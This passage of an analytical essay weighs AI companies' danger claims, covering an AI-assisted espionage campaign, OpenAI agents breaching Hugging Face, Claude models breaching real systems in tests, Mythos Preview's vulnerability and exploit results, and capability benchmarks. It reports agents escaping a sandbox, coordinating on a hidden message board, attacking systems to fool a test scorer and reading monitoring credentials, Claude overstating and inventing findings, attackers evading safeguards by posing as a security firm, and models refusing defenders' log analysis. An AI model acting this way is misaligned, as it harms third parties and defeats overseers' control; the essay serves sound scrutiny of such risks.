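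The report also includes admissions that would not appear in a pure advertisement. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after publication, the company corrected the summary's claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". The error was large and made the attack sound much more spectacular than it was.

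The figure of 80 to 90 per cent depends on what Anthropic counted as work. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest account in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. A human operator also had to review Claude's results before the next stage began. The report's percentage seems to include running the operation but not building the framework. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Claude did 85 of the 100 hours of work needed to run the campaign, and people had spent another 200 hours building the framework, Claude's share would be 85 per cent of the operation but only 28 per cent of the whole project.

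Klein's other estimate, that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, is more useful. If that is right, Claude gave the attackers a great deal of help, even though the attack was, in his words, "not fully automatic". But both estimates come from Anthropic, and outsiders could not check them.

That was the main complaint from security researchers. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf ones that existing tools could detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but said that nobody outside could tell which tasks the AI had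 accelerated or how often people had intervened. Klein answered that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and laboratories that had agreements with it. Some of them may have been able to confirm the attack, but private confirmation doesn't help the public decide whether to believe the company.

Some press coverage exaggerated Anthropic's claims. An otherwise sceptical CyberScoop article opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least thirty organisations, when Anthropic had claimed thirty targets and a few successful breaches.

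Anthropic sells AI, so it stood to gain from the report, which ends by advising security teams to try AI for defence. But the report also told customers that spies had got past Anthropic's safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. That admission could weaken customers' trust in the safeguards, which makes the misuse itself quite believable. The claims about how autonomously the AI acted and about the link to the Chinese state still rest on Anthropic's word.

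### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, the victim was the first to report the attack. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download, announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from end to end, that the company's logs contained more than 17,000 recorded events, and that the company did not know which model was responsible. No AI company had yet claimed the attack, so the report cannot have been an AI company's marketing. Hugging Face also had the logs to support its account, though hacked companies do tend to describe their attackers as formidable.

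OpenAI admitted five days later that its own models had breached Hugging Face's systems, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the models' hacking skills on ExploitGym. It had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it applies to customers' use. According to OpenAI, the models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

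OpenAI then invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. An agent here is a model that a scaffold lets work through many steps on its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

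METR also corrected OpenAI's explanation. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to generate a valid answer for any task. Many had received impossible tasks, and their notes show that they expected the scorer to reject an answer they had not earned in the intended way. According to METR, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

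This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic offered about GTG-1002. The victim, the company at fault and an outside investigator worked from different records and agree on the central facts. But the investigator, METR, was not completely independent. OpenAI set the scope, provided the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and it did not check OpenAI's own technical report. METR admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. People who study dangerous AI behaviour also have some interest in finding it. Even so, METR contradicted OpenAI about the motive for the attack, which suggests that it had real freedom.

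OpenAI's first statement also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its staff did notice suspicious activity, but they needed Hugging Face's help to find out what it was. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network. The next day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found. OpenAI realised that it was the attacker only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

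OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a security alert on 27 June to agents using a message board, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. In some training runs, the models had received rewards after using similar methods. Axios also reports that on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

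OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. Its July statement mentioned one victim. A week later it added that its models had got into four accounts at four other services during the incident, and it disclosed the warning signs from May and June only in its technical report on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts that first update with the 23 pages that the victim had already published. Successively worse disclosures can be a sign of concealment, but an honest investigation also produces them while it is under way, and METR says that OpenAI's understanding was changing throughout its visits. OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after it found out, so that delay is not suspicious. Its failure to notice for a week is more worrying, because a company that does not watch its models closely can sincerely report that nothing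 has gone wrong.

The incident may still have made the models look more dangerous than they are. OpenAI called it unprecedented and wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which is a slightly boastful way to describe breaking into another firm. Hugging Face's later report, as Forlini describes it in her July article, found that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. Unlike ordinary subscribers, the agents also had very large amounts of computing power and ran without filters. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but METR was not asked to check this. The agents are still dangerous, because they got control of a production server even though most of their actions failed.

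The other obvious objection is that people had told the model what to do, as Quanta pointed out about TaskRabbit. OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face, and METR found that they joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Forlini suggested in July that they might not have considered it cheating, which now looks too generous. Still, she notes in August that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. This omission is unfortunate, because the TaskRabbit story changed a good deal once outsiders had read the prompts.

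Hugging Face's experience also shows that safeguards can hinder defenders. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, the models refused much of the work because a log full of attack commands looks like an attack. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have an open-weight model ready to run on their own computers. The company hosts open models and so stands to benefit from this advice, but the incident supports it.

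### Incidents that companies found afterwards

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic says it began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests in response to the OpenAI incident. The earliest case dated from April (Willison, 2026), so Anthropic had failed to notice it for about three months.

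The circumstances were different from OpenAI's. According to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, Anthropic blamed wrongly configured test environments from outside suppliers. It had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that attacks a real company after mistaking it for a practice target has made an error that its testers set up. But the model's behaviour once the target starts to look real also matters. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype) behaved differently at that point.

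Outsiders have much less evidence to check here than in the Hugging Face case. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* says that, by Anthropic's account, two of the three organisations had not noticed the breach, so the public knows about those two because Anthropic went looking and then told people. The disclosure was embarrassing, and its timing counts against the idea that Anthropic was trying to look powerful, because a company looking for frightening stories would not have left three of them in its files until a competitor had an accident. According to Axios, Meta has also said since the Hugging Face attack that its models hacked real systems during testing.

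In September, OpenAI reported another case, involving a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. It had learned of the incident in August. In July, when the victim had already gone public, OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of finding out. The slower disclosure looks more like reluctance than a desire for publicity, since a company that thought danger was good for sales would have had no commercial reason to wait. There can be other good reasons for a delay, such as giving the owner of a system time to secure it.

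The companies also had practical reasons to keep quiet. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reports, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The pauses in training that followed also delayed the company's work. In these cases understatement is a more serious worry than exaggeration, and most of it seems to have happened because the companies did not look for incidents.

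### Why the cases do not give a rate

None of this shows how often AI agents do such things. Anthropic's disclosure comes closest, because it includes the number of test runs the company searched. The company found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be treated as the chance that Claude will hack somebody.

The 141,006 runs were cybersecurity tests in which Claude could potentially have reached the internet, so the incident rate doesn't measure the risk in ordinary work such as tidying a spreadsheet. The rate also depends on how many test environments had the wrong settings, which reflects the suppliers more than the model. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so they were not six independent events. Anthropic may also have missed some incidents. If its search caught only half, the true figure would be twelve, and nobody has published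 an estimate of how many such a search misses.

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined, or 58 per cent. But METR says OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, and if the total was 20,000, the share falls to 3.5 per cent. The agents read one another's messages and followed one another's assignments, so neither percentage predicts the next experiment very well, and it may be more accurate to count one attack than 700 separate decisions to attack.

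According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 incidents in which the leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. The list shows that the Hugging Face attack was not unique, but it cannot show whether agents are becoming less reliable, because the number will also grow when more people use agents or companies start checking their logs. If agents did ten times as much work next year and the list grew to 200, the rate per task would have fallen by more than half. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, which would at least make the counts comparable.

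The argument about exaggeration has the same problem, because it also relies on famous cases. GPT-2 and the TaskRabbit story are famous partly because they make the companies look foolish, and the Hugging Face attack is famous because it was alarming. Nobody has collected all the warnings that AI companies have issued since 2019, including the dull ones, and checked how many came true. The cases here show that companies have exaggerated and that some of the dangers are real, but they don't show how likely a company's next warning is to be right.

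## Independent tests of one danger claim: Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders have tested Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview more than most such warnings, partly because it was so specific. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of it. The company claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all of them without human guidance, and that these included some in every major operating system and web browser.

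Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It hoped to give them time to fix that software before attackers got a similar model, which it expected to happen soon. In April, Anthropic said it wanted to eventually offer models this capable to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

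Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version with safeguards. It had described this plan in April, and it gave Mythos 5, released the same day, only to vetted partners. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that the April restriction was a sales campaign, though Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. In October Anthropic moved the vetted partners into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

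### Searching, recognising, checking and exploiting

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic got its results. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one. Many copies of the model then read a different file each, starting with the files rated most likely to have a vulnerability. Each copy ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

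Finding and exploiting flaws therefore involves several tasks, and a model can be good at some and bad at others. Searching depends largely on money, because anyone who can pay can run more copies of a model on more files. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs through OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash machines over the internet, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues admit that nobody could have picked that run in advance.

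Once the search reaches the flawed code, the model still has to recognise the flaw, which depends more on reasoning than on money. It also has to avoid raising false alarms about safe code, which matters more as the search widens because nearly all the code in a mature program is safe. For one common type of flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access, a standard tool can check the model's findings. If the model's test case triggers the error, the flaw is real. This helps weaker models too. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 found 112 flaws that the company sent to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and all were real.

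Building an exploit is usually the hardest part, because modern software has several layers of protection. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it. Anthropic's announcement gave three flaws as examples. Carlini and colleagues say one of them, in the video software FFmpeg, is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

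Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some of them it published hashes, digital fingerprints that will later let readers confirm that Anthropic had a given document in April, but a hash can't show that a flaw is serious. The figure of thousands depends on extrapolation. Security contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But Anthropic was sending them the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

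### Can cheap models find the same flaws?

Most critics had no access to Mythos Preview, so they tested whether other models could do the same things. The most widely quoted test came within two days from AISLE, which sells an automated system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort describes how AISLE extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to eight small or cheap models. Each model got a single request and no tools.

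All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let a stranger take full control of some machines over a network. One of the eight had only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models, even though AISLE's request included a hint about what to look for. Only OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully. Kimi K2 partly explained it, and Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

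Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model, and that Anthropic's announcement overstated how exclusive these abilities were. He did not deny that Mythos Preview was very capable. AISLE sells such a system and can run it on any company's models, so the conclusion suits its business. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, called the announcement marketing hype and cited AISLE's test as his main evidence. He reportedly advises AISLE. AISLE published its full transcripts, so readers can judge the test for themselves.

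The test had a serious gap, though. When a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then gave seven models the repaired code, and five of them mostly raised false alarms. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Altogether, 13 of the 19 answers about the repaired code were wrong.

This makes the score of eight out of eight less impressive. Three of the models reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so an engineer could not tell from the mere report of a flaw which version the model had been given. The models did describe the real flaw in the original code correctly, which they could not have done just by reporting flaws indiscriminately. Repaired code also looks much like the flawed code it replaces, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower.

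Even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a problem in a wide search. Fort suggests running cheap models over everything instead of relying on one expensive model to look in the right places. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, the small units that code is divided into, averaging 1,000 tokens each. At $0.11 per million tokens, a cheap model could read all of them for $11. But if it wrongly flagged one safe function in ten, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If an engineer needed half an hour to dismiss each one, that would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work. Automatic checks could remove most of these alarms, which supports Fort's view that the system around the model matters.

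Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test that came closer to Anthropic's conditions. Semgrep, which sells software for scanning code, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. It ran Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus eight times each. None fully identified either flaw, though Qwen named the right OpenBSD function in all eight attempts (only once as its main finding) and GPT-5.4 got fairly close to the FreeBSD flaw twice.

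The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the basic FreeBSD problem every time, and Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw once in eight attempts. Semgrep wrote in its summary that the models failed without "extremely revealing hints". That seems accurate only if showing a model the right function counts as such a hint, which it arguably does.

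The two tests agree more than their headlines suggest. AISLE located the relevant code itself and tested whether the models could recognise the flaw in it. Semgrep ran a similar test with single functions and got similar results. In both, the FreeBSD flaw was easy for most models and the OpenBSD flaw was hard. When Semgrep gave the models a whole file, they also had to work out where to look, and they failed to do so. AISLE later reported that its own system had rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models, but it made no such claim about the OpenBSD flaw.

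Neither company ran Mythos Preview, so neither test measures how far ahead it was. Eight attempts is also a small number, since a model with a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it in all eight about two times in three. An attacker who could afford a hundred attempts with that model would almost certainly find the flaw.

### curl and Firefox

Well-known flaws are an imperfect test because the testers already know where they are. Two open-source projects also used Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws, with very different results.

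curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and AISLE (2026) says it runs on more than 30 billion devices. In May a scan of its roughly 176,000 lines of code with Mythos Preview produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity. It rejected three as false alarms and classed the other as an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it found flaws much better than the AI tools curl had used before, though he considers modern AI tools in general far better than the older kind of code scanner.

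Stenberg has no rival scanner to sell, which makes his judgment more appealing as evidence than that of most people in this dispute. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year, so Mythos Preview could find only what they had missed. Stenberg also did not run the scan himself, so he could not vary the instructions or try again.

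There were more vulnerabilities to find in curl. In June it released fixes for 18, its most ever in one release. SecurityWeek reported that four were of medium severity and 14 of low severity. AISLE had found six of them and says the next most successful AI security company found three.

AISLE reported a similar result in August. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a 24 August post in which Stenberg said that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool had also found nothing. AISLE then sent curl 29 reports, and within days the curl team had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This is good evidence for AISLE's system, because curl's developers decided which reports described real vulnerabilities. It is weaker evidence about Mythos, because nobody made sure that the tools had the same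 time and money, and AISLE can choose which of its comparisons to publicise. AISLE also knows curl well, because its software checks proposed changes to the program.

In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities to the curl project. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He does not think Anthropic says which model the service uses, so this was not a test of Mythos Preview. Still, the service found these 41 real problems less than three months after Mythos had supposedly found nothing more. Some may have been in new code, but the rest suggest that whether a tool finds anything depends a good deal on how somebody runs it.

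By contrast, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company fixed 423 security bugs in April, including 271 that Mythos Preview had identified and that were fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The model also found about a third of another 111 bugs fixed that month, so it accounted for roughly 73 per cent of the total. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla’s agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, the previous monthly record was 76, in March.

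These 271 flaws are much better evidence than Anthropic's own count of thousands. Mozilla's engineers had to confirm and fix them, and a browser maker gains little by announcing that it shipped hundreds of flaws, though it gains something by being seen to fix them.

But Mozilla attributes the jump to better technique as well as better models, and it had spent months building and improving its own scaffold. It had already used Opus 4.6 to find what it considered an impressive number of flaws. Unless both models are run on the same code, nobody can tell how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found.

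A high severity rating doesn't mean that an attacker could use the flaw, either. Mozilla usually assigns the rating based on how the program crashes, without building an exploit. Firefox also runs the code that handles web pages in a walled-off process, so an attacker generally needs several flaws to take over the browser. Mozilla's logs showed its AI system repeatedly trying a way out of that process that the company had already closed. The fix worked even though it wasn't designed to stop an AI system, which is encouraging for defenders.

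The results for the two projects probably differ because Firefox is far larger than curl and handles untrusted data in many more ways, so it had more flaws left to find. With a good scaffold, Mythos Preview can evidently find many real flaws in a large, complicated program, but in a small, well-maintained one it may find few that other tools would miss.

Mythos's performance also depends on the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested it on web application flaws that let one user reach another user's data. Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws (14 per cent) and came 15th out of 17 configurations, though 80 per cent of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5 found 38 per cent, and the open-weight model GLM 5.2 found 16 per cent at $4.29 a run.

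That ranking is shaky because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and scored it differently from the other models. Semgrep also found that changing the scaffold could change another model's score by a factor of 6.5. Semgrep sells a scaffold, so it has a reason to stress this, but the finding still makes models harder to rank. At the least, Semgrep's results don't support the idea that Mythos was ahead at every kind of security work.

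### Building exploits and attacking a network

Most of these tests leave out the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes as Anthropic's main concern. Anthropic's technical post of 7 April had already discussed exploits at length. This suggests that Anthropic was not simply changing its claim when it published the paper in May, after critics had shown that cheaper models could recognise some of the flaws.

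That post describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, and Mozilla had since repaired them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181. Because both models started from the same flaws, the gap reflects skill at building exploits rather than at finding flaws. In another internal test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten up-to-date targets and Opus 4.6 of none.

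These are Anthropic's own figures, and an exploit for the JavaScript engine alone does not take over the whole browser. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. That would be alarming if it happened regularly, but we can't tell from an anecdote how many such attempts failed.

Other testers found a similar gap. The ExploitBench benchmark measures how far models get towards exploiting 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of them. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to the public, did so on one or two, though it was much cheaper to run. Semgrep, which was sceptical of the "Mythos-class" label in August, also wrote in *Mythos* that the model's biggest advance was in generating exploits.

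Ziegler (2026) calls Mythos Preview "a major advance" in *Mythos for Offensive Security* and says it is substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when it has the source code. Ziegler works for XBOW, which sells automated security testing and tried the model at Anthropic's invitation. Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 when both had to examine websites from their code alone, but XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it cost so much less. XBOW has a reason to be polite if it wants to be invited again, so its reservation about cost may be more informative than its praise.

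*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a broader test. The model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to taking complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at least $2,500 at Anthropic's listed prices for Mythos Preview.

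The simulated network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, it lacked the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, because it could not get past the ordinary office computers. AISI has no product to sell, but it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and it would have less work if AI posed no danger.

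GPT-5.5 later performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulation, which critics took as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. But AISI's first results apparently came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April, so comparisons that use those results probably understate the model's lead. AISI has since tested the launch version too. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, even though its score seems to come from the launch version. Mythos Preview was clearly better at reading source code and building exploits, but its advantage in general hacking was much smaller.

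### Exclusivity and danger

The core of Anthropic's claim has held up. Mozilla's engineers confirmed that Mythos Preview could find many serious flaws, and the model was much better than its public rivals at turning flaws into exploits. The claim that it surpassed all but the most skilled humans has less support, because none of these tests compared the model with skilled people on the same task. Anthropic also encouraged the impression that finding such flaws required a model that only Anthropic had. AISLE's results at curl are good evidence that this was wrong, at least for a company with a well-designed system.

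AISLE's first test doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, though people often cite it as if it did. If a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens can recognise a flaw that lets strangers take over a computer, Anthropic's model is less special, but the computer's owner is no safer, because an attacker can run an open-weight model without Anthropic's permission.

Cheap alternatives do reduce the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers could exploit 120 flaws a year with the model. If they could already exploit 100 without it, the release would add only 20, and withholding the model would achieve little. If they could exploit only ten without it, the release would add 110. Restricting access is much easier to justify in the second case, even though people face ten times as much danger in the first while the model is withheld.

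In April, the truth was probably nearer the first case for recognising flaws and, judging by ExploitBench, nearer the second for building exploits. AISLE asked its small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave sensible answers, but it never had them build and run an exploit. Fort himself thinks Mythos Preview stood apart at building exploits, but argues that this matters less because defenders seldom need them. That is a fair point about the market for security tools, but building exploits is the skill an attacker needs most.

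So Anthropic had a reasonable case for restricting the model temporarily, even though cheaper models could do part of the same work. It expected others to catch up, and the benefit of the restriction depended on how much software the partners could repair before then. Mozilla had shipped fixes for its 271 flaws well before Fable 5 came out in June.

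## Benchmarks and trend lines: are capabilities still improving?

Mythos Preview was one model, and most of its tests concerned security. Researchers track whether AI models in general are still improving by giving the same tests to many models over several years. Outsiders run several of these tests, so the results depend much less on the companies' word than launch announcements do.

### How a score becomes a trend

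A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model tries to solve each one by changing the code, and its score is the percentage of problems for which the changed code passes automatic tests. AI companies choose which results to publish when they launch a model, and outside groups then run some of the same benchmarks.

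A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because weak models all score close to 0 per cent and strong ones close to 100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume that a single number can represent each model's capability, and they give each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another, its slope, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. They then find the values that best fit all the available scores.

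Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2 × (capability − 140))). A model with a capability of 140 would score 50 per cent, one at 150 would score 88 per cent and one at 160 would score 98 per cent. The second improvement is as large as the first, but it adds only 10 points to the score instead of 38. A harder benchmark would show the second improvement clearly. Epoch can put both benchmarks on one scale by using the scores of models tested on both.

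Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its scale, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards. It also uses scores that developers report, which it admits may be cherry-picked. Google DeepMind funded the method paper and its researchers worked on it, but this has not visibly helped Google. Of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI and only two from Google.

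METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a person. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in ten minutes. METR is a nonprofit and chooses its own tasks, but it depends on the companies for early access to their models.

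### The record since GPT-4

The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. GPT-4 had scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and no model beat it for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus did so by a third of a point. Anyone who looked at the index in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace had risen from about 8 points a year to about 15, and dated the change to April 2024.

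The scores are too uncertain to settle most arguments about which company is ahead. Fable 5's 90 per cent interval is 159 to 166 and GPT-5.5 Pro's is 159 to 165, so their order could easily be wrong. The rise since GPT-4, whose interval is 121 to 130, is much larger than any of these margins.

Time horizons have grown just as steadily. METR's January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in May METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Mythos Preview. On the January figures, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

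The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. This doesn't apply to the later growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises with length roughly as METR assumes.

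Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts models into simple game-like environments without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September under the same standard conditions. The increase probably exaggerates the improvement in general ability, since developers can see which skills a new benchmark requires and work on them, but it is still strong evidence that models were improving.

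Britain's AISI found a similar trend on its own tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in late 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time.

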